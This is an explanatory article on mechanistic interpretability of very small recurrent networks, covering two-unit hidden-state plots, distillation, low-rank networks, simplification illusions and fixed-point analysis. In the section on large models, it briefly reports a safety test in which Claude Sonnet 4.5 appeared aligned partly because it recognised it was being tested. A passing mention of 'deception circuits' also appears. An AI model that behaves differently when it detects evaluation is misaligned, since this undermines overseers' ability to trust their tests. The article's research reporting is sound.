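# Explaining very small sequence models through two-dimensional pictures of their hidden states

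## Recurrent networks, hidden states and mechanistic explanation

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, by the same rule at each step. The network carries nothing else from one step to the next. With two hidden units, the list has two entries, so every hidden state is a point in a plane and researchers can plot the network's whole memory. People in machine learning and neuroscience use networks this small to find out what training has produced and to compare it with a solution worked out by hand or from theory.

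RNNs are one kind of sequence model. A sequence model takes input that comes in an order (words in a sentence, a mouse's past choices, a row of numbers), and its output can depend on that order. The large language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers, another kind, which can look back at earlier items directly. An RNN can use only what its hidden state retains of earlier items. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* that memory therefore limits RNNs more than transformers. They give two reasons to care about RNNs anyway. Neuroscientists commonly use them as models of cognition, and engineers have returned to recurrent designs for long sequences because these need less computation and memory.

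### The update rule

Write $h_t$ for the hidden state just before the item $x_t$ arrives. A simple RNN computes the next state as

$$h_{t+1} = f(W_{hh} h_t + W_{hi} x_t).$$

$W_{hh}$ and $W_{hi}$ are grids of fixed numbers, called weights. The first multiplies the old state and the second multiplies the new input. The function $f$ acts on each entry of the sum separately, and a common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the final state would just be a weighted sum of the inputs.

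After the last item, a third grid, the readout, turns the hidden state into logits, one score for each possible answer: $\text{logits} = W_{oh} h_n$. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

A model's parameters are all the numbers learned during training. They stay fixed while the network reads a sequence, whereas the hidden state changes with every item. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) rely on this distinction in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, because a network with only one or two hidden units can still have 40 to 80 parameters, so the rule for updating its tiny memory can still be complicated.

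The details of the rule vary. Ji-An and colleagues use gated recurrent units, which have extra weights that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Sharma and colleagues apply $f$ to the old state before multiplying it, rather than to the sum. The general form $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$ covers all of these. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) use it to treat four architectures at once in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. In every version, the next state depends only on the present state and the present input.

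### A two-unit network in numbers

A small example makes the vocabulary concrete. Its weights come from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, released in January 2026. The network reads two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with only two numbers is the smaller one. Positions count from 0. ARC's researchers set these particular weights by hand, so they are round:

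$$W_{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

That makes ten parameters. (With $d$ hidden units and $n$ possible answers, a network of this design has $d + d^2 + nd$.)

Suppose the input is 3 and then 1. The hidden state starts at (0, 0).

| Input | From the old state | From the input | Sum | New state after ReLU |
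|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (−3, 3) | (1, −1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) |

The readout turns the state (0, 2) into logits of −2 for position 0 and 2 for position 1, so the model correctly chooses position 1, which holds the smaller number. With the order reversed, 1 and then 3, the state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0). The logits are then 2 and −2, and the model correctly chooses position 0.

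Training normally sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples to lower the loss, which measures how bad the outputs are. For a choice between answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. In the example above, that probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^{-2}) \approx 0.982$, and the loss is about 0.018. If the output is a number, as in the task Sharma and colleagues study, the loss can be the squared difference between the output and its target.

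The training program adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, it computes how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed a little, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight from the second hidden unit to the logit for position 1, for instance, is currently 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to it on this example is (0.982 − 1) × 2, or about −0.036. With a step size of 0.1, the weight increases to 1.0036. The program does this for all ten weights and repeats it on further examples until the loss stops falling by much.

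Training lowers the loss, which is not quite the same as raising accuracy, the share of inputs on which the choice is right. Given 3 and then 2.9, the same network produces logits of −0.1 and 0.1. The choice is right, but the loss is about 0.60, more than thirty times higher than in the previous example. Doubling every readout weight would lower the loss on both examples without changing either choice. ARC notes that it trained its models on cross-entropy, plus a small penalty on large weights, and treats the gap between loss and accuracy as minor. Still, anyone interpreting a trained network's weights has to allow for this gap, since some of what they find may lower the loss without affecting which answers are right.

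The solution a network learns can also depend on its random starting point, which is set by a number called the seed, so that reusing the number reproduces the run. Because different seeds can lead to different solutions, an explanation of one trained network covers only its own seed until somebody checks others. ARC supplies five seeds of one of its larger networks for this kind of check, and warns that a method's estimate for a single model could be close by luck.

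### What a mechanistic explanation has to provide

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by the computation inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a network's parameters as implementing an algorithm learned in training rather than written by a programmer. It defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else practical with it, such as control it more precisely.

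Behaviour alone does not show how a network works, because different computations can give the same answers on a test. For example, multiplying the four entries of $W_{hh}$ in ARC's hand-built network by 100, with the other weights unchanged, makes the stored first number swamp almost any second number. The altered network's choice then depends almost entirely on whether the first number was positive. Both networks are always right on pairs with one positive and one negative number, but the altered one picks the wrong position when given 1 and then 3. Its accuracy is only about 75% on pairs of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Someone who saw only the results on mixed-sign pairs could not tell the two networks apart, but could do so by reading the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise point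 out that when two large models behave identically, one may rely on features that hold up in new situations and the other on a brittle shortcut.

The survey requires a mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals and support causal claims, which means changing something inside the model and observing the effect. In the worked example, if a researcher resets the hidden state from (3, 0) to (0, 0) after the first step, the second input moves it to (1, 0), the logits become 1 and −1, and the choice changes to position 0. This shows that the first number affects the answer through the stored 3, which a correlation between the stored value and the answer would not have established.

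Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. Decomposition is often the hard step because a single unit in a large network tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers also can't safely guess the algorithm from how a person would do the task. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face). People might do this with simple carries, but the transformer used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, and researchers understood its solution only in retrospect.

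### Large models in part, tiny models in full

Most of this work concerns language models with billions of parameters, which are only partly understood. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that near-complete accounts of large models still seemed far out of reach, but that highly incomplete ones had already been useful. Their leading example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Without needing to know how the rest of the model worked, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its internal activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to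 roughly 8%.

Anthropic's own team has likewise moved away from its long-term agenda of understanding networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a substantial shift over the past year towards work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. Gao (2025) defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing partly that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. One way to pursue that aim is to train models that are easier to analyse. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI describes small circuits that are understandable and sufficient for simple behaviours, but concedes that the path from there to the most powerful models is long.

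ARC argues that researchers who want full understanding have put too much effort into partially understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Exceptions include earlier work on models that check whether brackets balance or do modular addition. *AlgZoo*'s models have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 but did not fully understand it. ARC reasons that if it is ever to be possible to fully understand a model with billions of parameters, it should first become fairly easy to do so for one with a few hundred.

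ARC suspects that the neglect comes partly from confusion about what a full explanation would be. Its answer is a mechanistic estimate, a figure for the model's loss or accuracy deduced from its structure rather than from running it on samples. For example, someone who knows only that a model picks one of ten answers can deduce an accuracy of 10%, though this is a very poor estimate. A better explanation gets closer to the true figure. This standard is demanding and unusual, since a researcher could tell a convincing story about every hidden unit and still fail to meet it.

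ARC calls full understanding of its models "practically a prerequisite" for the ambitious programme, because language models can easily do the same tasks. That seems right as a claim about difficulty. But a language model may not find the second-largest number in the way a tiny RNN does, so lessons from the small case may be more about method than content. The argument also has little force against the Google DeepMind team, which no longer aims at full understanding. The disagreement with that team is over whether partial understanding will continue to be enough.

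### Why two hidden units are a special case

Researchers also draw the hidden states of large networks, but they first have to reduce the states to two dimensions. They usually do this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most, and plot the states on the top two. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to networks trained to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and the top two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. That is a good result for this method, but about a tenth of the variance is still missing, and readers cannot tell from the plot whether the missing part matters. The team had to run further checks in the full space.

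A two-dimensional plot can show the entire hidden state of a network with two hidden units. If two sequences arrive at the same point, the network is in the same state after both, and the same later inputs must produce the same outputs. The plot therefore shows which differences between sequences the network has discarded as well as which it has kept. A plot of the first two units of a three-unit network cannot show this reliably, because the states (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) fall on the same point, yet the same next input can send them to different places. Sharma and colleagues chose a two-dimensional hidden state partly to make their networks easier to visualise, and then extended the analysis to larger ones. Even with a complete plot, somebody still has to work out why the points move as they do to understand the algorithm.

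### A short history

Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained simple recurrent networks on sentences and plotted the paths of their hidden states. Over the following years Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others extracted finite-state machines from networks trained on artificial grammars, while other groups trained small networks to count symbols. Barez and colleagues count Elman's and Giles's work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although it came long before the term. In the mid-2010s researchers inspected individual units in recurrent networks that processed text. Meanwhile, neuroscientists were analysing trained RNNs as dynamical systems, looking for states at which the network comes to rest and studying the motion around them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied that approach to language in 2019. Recent work has deliberately returned to small models.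 *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) combines simplified models of memory with a survey of more than 35,000 trained networks. In July 2025 Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks of a few units to the choices of animals and people. ARC released *AlgZoo* in January 2026, and Sharma and colleagues published their geometric account of memory in two-unit networks later that year.

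## Three ways to get a two-dimensional hidden state

Most recurrent networks have far more than two hidden units, so drawing their hidden states in a plane usually requires a reduction, which simplifies the model, its task or both to leave two coordinates to plot. Researchers do this in three ways. They train a two-unit network from scratch on a simpler version of the task, train a two-unit network to imitate a larger one (distillation), or keep the larger network and plot its state on two axes.

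The resulting plots look much alike, but they don't all show the same amount. Write $z_t$ for the plotted point at step $t$. The plot is complete if that point and the next input together determine the next point, and the point alone determines the output:

$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, x_t), \qquad \text{output}_t = G(z_t).$$

If the hidden state has more than two dimensions, a two-dimensional plot shows only a projection of it. Even a complete plot describes only the network it was made from, and may not explain a different network, or a brain, that the researcher wants to understand.

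### Training from scratch, and what the cuts remove

ARC's ten-parameter network and the two-unit networks of Sharma and colleagues started from random weights, not from a larger network. Their plots show the whole hidden state, because it has only two dimensions. But a small network trained from scratch is a different network, not a simplified version of a larger one. It solves an easier problem, which may lack whatever made the original problem interesting.

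The task of finding the second-largest number shows how much a single cut can remove. A program that reads a long sequence from left to right can solve it by keeping the largest number so far, $a$, and the second-largest, $b$, along with their positions. When a new number $x$ arrives, it updates them to

$$a' = \max(a, x), \qquad b' = \max(b, \min(a, x)).$$

On the sequence 5, 2, 9, 4, the pair $(a, b)$ is (5, 2) after two items, then (9, 5), then still (9, 5), so the answer is position 0, which holds the 5. The program can't update $b$ without knowing $a$, so it has to track the maximum even though the maximum isn't the answer. With two items, the second-largest number is the smaller one, so the sign of $x_0 - x_1$ determines the answer. The network still has to remember the first number until the second arrives, but it doesn't have to track a maximum. In a network with 16 units and ten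 items, ARC found units that hold approximate running maxima, which nobody could have learned about from the two-item version.

Reducing the sequence to two items also removes the need for a nonlinear function. A single unit without ReLU could compute $x_1 - x_0$ and be right every time. No linear network can always be right with three items. Its logits would be weighted sums of the inputs, so the logits for the average of two sequences would be the average of their logits. Position 0 holds the second-largest number in both (0, 1, −2) and (0, −3, 1). A linear network that gets both right must therefore also choose position 0 for their average, (0, −1, −0.5), where 0 is the largest number and the right answer is position 2. The two-item network doesn't need its ReLU, but its weights have to compensate for it.

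Something similar can happen to memory. Sharma and colleagues train networks to output the number they read $k$ steps earlier. At each step, such a network needs $k + 1$ inputs, the one it must output now and the $k$ it must output later. If $k = 1$, a linear network with two units can store each of the two numbers in its own unit. At each step, the new input goes into unit 1, the old content of unit 1 moves to unit 2, and the readout copies unit 2. The inputs 4, 7, 5 produce the states (4, 0), (7, 4), (5, 7) and the correct outputs 0, 4, 7.

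If $k = 2$, a linear network with two units can't be perfect. The output must not depend on the two newest inputs, so the network must store both in directions perpendicular to the readout direction. In a plane, those two directions lie on the same line. The step that takes an input from the first direction to the second therefore only rescales it, and the next step rescales it by the same factor. The third-newest input, which the output needs, is then also perpendicular to the readout direction and contributes nothing.

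In general, a linear network can hold as many past inputs as it has units. Inputs compete for space only beyond that limit, and Sharma and colleagues note that a network with enough capacity would store them in perpendicular directions. Someone who plotted only the one-step delay could reasonably conclude that recurrent networks store their memories separately. Removing units while keeping the delay creates the competition that Sharma and colleagues wanted, whereas shortening the delay removes it.

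A shorter delay can also change which mechanism a network learns. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, which in its published version covers about 80,000 trained networks, describes two ways of holding a cue through a delay. The state may pass through a region where it moves slowly, or it may travel around a closed loop. The paper also maps which mechanism training produces at different delay lengths and training step sizes. Somebody who shortens the delay to save computing time may therefore study a mechanism that the longer task wouldn't have produced.

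Cutting the inputs to one per step, as in most of the two-unit plots, also removes the choice of which inputs to drop. When Sharma and colleagues gave a two-unit network five inputs of unequal importance at every step, it kept all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only the most important one with a delay of three or more. It held each input for the whole delay or not at all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, counts holding $d$ inputs through a delay of $k$ as $d(k+1)$ combinations of input and age. By this count, the network held 5, 6, 6 and 4 combinations at delays of zero to three, and keeping a second input at a delay of three would have taken 8.

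Neither ARC's networks nor those of Sharma and colleagues have biases, the constants that many networks add to the sum at each step. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles every hidden state and every logit, so the network's choice stays the same. This is harmless for finding the second-largest number, because doubling doesn't change the order of the numbers. But such a network can't learn to tell whether a number is greater than 3, since it has to give 2 and 4 the same answer. Leaving out biases can also lead a network to learn a substitute for them. If the inputs don't average zero, Sharma and colleagues' linear networks use the overlap between stored inputs as a makeshift bias, and adding a real bias to the output removes the term of the loss that favours this.

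Removing the nonlinear function can prevent a network from forgetting inputs sharply. The linear network for the one-step delay drops each number completely after outputting it, but when Sharma and colleagues trained linear networks to hold more inputs than they had units, old inputs faded gradually. With a ReLU in the update rule, a network holding more inputs than it has units can discard an input in a single step. The arrangement of the hidden state also depends on how often inputs are nonzero in the training data. In networks with linear memory and a ReLU on the output, the directions that hold the relevant inputs span about 90 degrees of the plane when nonzero inputs are common and about 270 degrees when they are rare, with an abrupt change in between. Training at only one frequency will therefore show only one of these arrangements.

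### Imitating a larger network

Distillation leaves the task alone and changes what the small network learns from. Ji-An and colleagues use it to model the choices of individual people and animals, who rarely provide enough data to train a network each. They first train a teacher network with 20 hidden units on many subjects at once. The teacher receives a short list of numbers that identifies the subject as an extra input, so it can share what the subjects have in common and still predict each of them differently. Then they train a tiny student network for one subject. The student's target is the probability that the teacher gives to each action $a$ at each trial $t$, rather than the action that the subject actually took:

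$$L = -\sum_t \sum_a p_{\text{teacher}}(a_t = a)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(a_t = a).$$

Suppose the teacher gives "left" a probability of 0.7 on some trial. A student that also gives 0.7 has a loss of 0.61 on that trial, and one that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, so the student does best by copying the teacher's uncertainty. If the target were the recorded choice, "left", the student that gives 0.9 would have the lower loss. The probability contains more information than a single choice, so the student needs fewer trials.

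Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, did this with about 600,000 trials from 641 people choosing between two slot machines. They trained a two-dimensional student for each person to predict the teacher's logits. They also restricted the readout so that each coordinate of the hidden state feeds only one of the two options. Without such a restriction, the plot would still show the whole hidden state but be harder to read, because neither axis would need to mean anything on its own.

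The plot shows the student's entire hidden state, but it may be a poor guide to the teacher, because training only makes the two models' outputs match. A stand-in with the right outputs may still contain features and circuits that the original lacks, which Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. They ask whether the absence of "deception circuits" in a stand-in would justify calling the original safe, and their account of the problem implies that it would not.

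A student can imitate its teacher closely without capturing what made the teacher good. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear models to the outputs of trained networks on several regression datasets. Some imitated their network closely but failed to recover its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they did substantially worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A two-unit recurrent network is much more flexible than a linear model, so the result may not carry over in full, but it shows that agreement with the teacher is the wrong score to rely on. Xiong and colleagues also tested their students on real human choices, which the students predicted better than the best-known cognitive models did. That test is more relevant to them because they used the teacher only to understand people, but it would be of little help to someone who wants to understand the teacher.

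### Two axes through a large network

A researcher who wants to study the large network itself can keep it and look for two good axes on which to plot its hidden state. Principal component analysis always gives two axes, but the plot leaves out part of the hidden state unless every state lies in the plane they span.

A cleverer option is to restrict the recurrent weights so that two numbers are enough. A grid of weights has rank one if it equals $m n^\top$ for two lists of numbers $m$ and $n$. Multiplying the state $x$ by such a grid boils the state down to a single number, $\kappa = n^\top x$, and then feeds that number back to all the units in the proportions given by $m$. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, use networks that change continuously rather than in steps. Leaving out the inputs, their rule for a rank-one network is

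$$\tau \dot{x} = -x + \tanh(m\kappa + b),$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$, $\tau$ sets the speed, $b$ holds the biases, and tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1. Multiplying both sides by $n^\top$ gives

$$\tau \dot{\kappa} = -\kappa + n^\top \tanh(m\kappa + b).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the fixed weights and $\kappa$, so we can plot the memory of a 100-unit network exactly on a line. For rank two, the weights are a sum of two such products, and the same step gives two equations whose only variables are $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. The plane is complete in the sense defined above if the output also depends only on these two numbers, as it does in Dinc and colleagues' networks.

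A network's hidden state can have more dimensions than the rank of its recurrent weights, because an input can add a dimension. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) add the input outside the nonlinear function, along a direction $m$. They show that if a linear rank-one network with one input starts from zero, its hidden state stays in the plane spanned by $m$ and $u$, where $u$ is the direction of the recurrent weights' output. Four numbers, each an overlap between two of the network's weight vectors, determine everything the network computes.

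An exact plot fully describes what the network does now, but not how further training will change it. Ger and Barak built two networks that agreed on those four numbers but differed in others, such as the length of $u$. The two had identical activity and outputs, even when the inputs were noisy. Yet when the researchers trained both on the same task, one network's loss stalled on a plateau for a while and the other's didn't. Predicting how such a network will learn takes ten numbers rather than four.

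Whether the plane is exact also depends on when the network is restricted to rank two. A network that has rank two throughout training has an exact plane, but it is a restricted network, much as a two-unit network is. Dinc and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm, because unrestricted networks often arrive at low-dimensional solutions anyway. Cutting an ordinary network down to rank two after training gives an approximation, and its quality has to be checked on the inputs that matter.

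### When the simplified view and the network part ways

The main objection to two-axis views is that they can match the network on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) argued this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets whose partners stood at least ten positions earlier. On the test sets, they were perfect when arrangements of opening and closing brackets from training reappeared with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

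Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention, which finds the matching bracket. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In these models, each query and key was a list of 32 numbers. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions that accounted for most of their variation. They then ran the simplified model instead of only looking at the plot. With as few as four directions left, it made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. Its predictions differed considerably on new arrangements, where the original was still nearly perfect. Grouping the keys and queries into clusters led to the same kind of gap.

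The leading directions seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, but missed the finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar strings. Forcing all attention onto the single best match, a change that uses no data, produced a simplified model that was faithful to the original except on deeper nesting, where it performed slightly better. So a simplified view can underrate or overrate how well a network will generalise.

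They repeated the test on four-layer models that predicted the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and again found better agreement on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that appeared to copy names from earlier in the code. When they kept only 16 of its 64 directions, agreement on repeated words dropped to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the unfamiliar languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

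Friedman and colleagues considered two explanations. The axes may come from the wrong data, in which case including new data when choosing them should help. Or the network may depend on features that account for little of the variation, in which case new data may not help. Later work supports the second explanation at least in part. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to make two separate yes-or-no judgements about the same input, one easy and one hard. It learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy judgement accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so a plot of the top components shows clear clusters for the easy judgement and very little sign of the hard one.

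In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) found much the same in recurrent networks, which none of those experiments used. They trained networks to move along a track and stop at a reward zone. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out its location by adding up its speed. The top two principal components formed a loop that matched positions on the track. These components also affected behavior. When the researchers held them at values that correspond to the reward zone, the simulated animal stopped all along the track.

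Still, two components weren't enough. Four were enough to track location, but performance was impaired. Collecting more than 99% of the rewards required 15 components, and doing so at unfamiliar speeds required more than 35. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, yet holding it fixed cut performance on uncued trials by 93%.

Cutting the recurrent weights to low rank after training gave a similar result. Rank five was enough to earn over 75% of the rewards at the training speeds, but at one set of new speeds even rank 128 earned no rewards on uncued trials. Hawes and Nolan found that this happens because the two strongest components of the weights give the wrong location when the speed changes, and many weak components correct the error one step later. The two-dimensional picture shows the estimated location but not these corrections.

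This is strong evidence against treating the leftover dimensions as noise. It is weaker evidence against networks trained at rank two from the start, because they had to learn the task without the weak components. Their hidden states can be plotted exactly in two dimensions, but the networks may be worse at the task.

Choosing new axes for new data does help in some settings. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, work on language models, where researchers often describe a model's activity with a learned dictionary of directions. New kinds of text rotate the set of directions that the model mainly uses. They measure the mismatch as

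$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F,$$

where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects activity onto the directions most active on the new text, $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ projects it onto the dictionary's main directions, and the bars measure the overall size of the difference. Under mild conditions, the avoidable part of the error on new text lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$. Their remedy rotates the dictionary to match the new activity and then refits it, using unlabelled examples and no gradient descent. In tests of whether the directions really affect the model's behaviour, it did as well as retraining the dictionary or better. But Lim and colleagues need samples of the new data, so the method can't warn anyone about inputs that nobody has collected. It also selects directions by how much activity they carry, and would probably pass over a weak but vital one like Hawes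 and Nolan's sixth component.

A stricter check is to disturb the network and its simplified version in matching ways and compare the results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) turns this into a formal test. A rule translates each change to the simple model's variables into a change inside the original, and the outputs should still agree. Passive observation can fail even if the system has only two dimensions. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) considers three such systems, in which the state decays to a resting point, adds up its inputs along a line, or settles into one of two wells. Their paths can look the same until the state is pushed off course. Even with such pushes, the fitted model has to be of a suitable kind, since a linear model can't represent the two wells. The pushes are easy to make in a two-unit network, where a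 researcher can put the state at any point in the plane and let it run. On a principal-component plot, the researcher also has to decide what to do with the dimensions the plot leaves out.

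## What a plot of the hidden state shows

To draw the state-space plot of a two-unit network, a researcher holds the input $x$ at one value, lays a grid of states over the plane, applies the update rule once to each state $h$, and draws an arrow from $h$ to the next state, $F(h, x)$. A trajectory is the series of states that the network goes through from a given start. While the input stays the same, a reader can trace a trajectory by following an arrow to its tip, then the arrow that begins there, and so on.

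If the network updates in steps, each arrow shows a jump from one state to the next. The network is never at the points in between, so the lines drawn for two trajectories can cross even if the trajectories share no state. If the state changes continuously, as in the rank-two networks of Dinc and colleagues, an arrow shows only the direction and speed of motion. Two paths can't cross in this case, because the state would have to leave the crossing in two directions at once.

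A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves where it is:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x).$$

A fixed point is stable if the network returns to it from every nearby state, and unstable if some nearby states move away. A saddle is an unstable fixed point that attracts along one direction and repels along another, so most trajectories that come close to it slow down and then veer off to one side. Saddles often lie on the border between two regions whose states move toward different stable points. A network with two stable points can store one yes-or-no fact until an input pushes the state across that border.

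Fixed points can also form a line. A rule that keeps the first coordinate and halves the second takes (3, 4) to (3, 2), then (3, 1), and so on towards (3, 0). Every point on the horizontal axis is fixed, and all other points move towards the axis, so it is called a line attractor. It can hold a running total because changes along the line last, while changes across it die away. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an approximate line attractor in their networks for judging reviews. Each network had about 500 approximate fixed points arranged along a curve. Positive words moved the state one way along the curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

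A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach, so a trajectory that repeats is not always on a limit cycle. With an input of zero, ARC's hand-built network keeps alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) if it starts at (3, 0), but between (2.9, 0) and (0, 2.9) if it starts at (2.9, 0). Neither loop attracts the other's states, so neither is a limit cycle.

There are also slow regions, where the state barely moves. On a coarse plot they are easy to mistake for fixed points, and over a short trial the difference may not matter. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, rank-two networks that delayed a response with a slow region did as well during the trial as those that used a limit cycle. After the trial, the cycling networks repeated the sequence of activity, while the others came to rest. Training had penalised neither behaviour. When the researchers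 added a 30-millisecond period after the response to the task, limit cycles became much more common. Much of a state-space plot may therefore describe behaviour in situations the network never meets.

### The eigenvalue test

A fixed point is stable if small displacements from it shrink over time. If the state is off by $\delta$, one step later it is off by about $J\delta$. The Jacobian $J$ is a two-by-two matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the new value of unit $i$ changes with the old value of unit $j$. An eigenvalue of $J$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some displacement is multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step. After $n$ steps, that displacement has been multiplied by $\lambda^n$, so it shrinks if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$.

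For two units, the eigenvalues follow from the trace $T = J_{11} + J_{22}$ and the determinant $D = J_{11}J_{22} - J_{12}J_{21}$:

$$\lambda = \frac{T \pm \sqrt{T^2 - 4D}}{2}.$$

| Fixed point | Sizes of the eigenvalues | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | both below 1 | $\lvert T \rvert < 1 + D$ and $D < 1$ |
| Saddle | one below 1, one above | $\lvert T \rvert > \lvert 1 + D \rvert$ |
| Repels in every direction | both above 1 | neither of the above, and no eigenvalue of size 1 |
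| Part of a line attractor (linear rule) | one equal to 1, the other below 1 in size | $T = 1 + D$ and $\lvert D \rvert < 1$ |

If $T^2 < 4D$, the eigenvalues are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{D}$, and the state turns around the fixed point as it approaches or leaves. Take a rule that rotates the plane by 90 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

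It sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.8), then to (−0.64, 0), then to (0, −0.512). The trace is 0 and the determinant is 0.64, so both eigenvalues have size 0.8 and the trajectory spirals into the origin. (Such a spiral can serve as a memory, since the angle depends on how long ago an input arrived.)

Maheswaranathan and colleagues use the size of an eigenvalue to calculate a lifetime, $\tau = \lvert 1/\ln\lvert\lambda\rvert \rvert$, the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its length. An eigenvalue of 0.8 gives a lifetime of about 4.5 steps. In one of their networks, the slowest direction had a lifetime on the order of 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review in that dataset was about 175 words long, so only a few directions could retain information from the beginning of a review to its end.

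The stability test taught in most dynamics courses looks similar but is for systems that change continuously. For those systems, a point is stable if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, and it is a saddle if the determinant is negative, as in Kartofelev's *Handout* (2023). This test can give wrong answers for a network that updates in steps. For example, a rule that halves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by −0.5 has a determinant of −0.25, which would indicate a saddle. But the rule takes (1, 1) to (0.5, −0.5) and then to (0.25, 0.25), moving towards a stable point at the origin.

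### ReLU borders and the decision line

The Jacobian only approximates a smooth network, such as one using tanh, near the fixed point, but it is exact for a ReLU network throughout any patch of the plane where the same ReLUs are active. The network applies a single weight matrix within each of these patches, which are called linear regions. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) counts $2^M$ regions for $M$ units, or four for two units.

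Where the borders run depends on the position of the ReLU in the update rule. Eisenmann and colleagues apply it to the old state, so the borders are always the two axes. ARC's networks apply it to the sum of the old state's contribution and the input's, so the borders move with the input. In the hand-built network, an old state $(a, b)$ and an input $x$ give the sums $b - a + x$ and $a - b - x$. These are always opposite numbers, so at most one can be positive, and only two of the four possible regions have any area:

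$$(a, b) \to \begin{cases} (b - a + x,\ 0) & \text{if } a - b < x, \\ (0,\ a - b - x) & \text{if } a - b > x. \end{cases}$$

The border is the line $a - b = x$, and a larger input slides it to the right.

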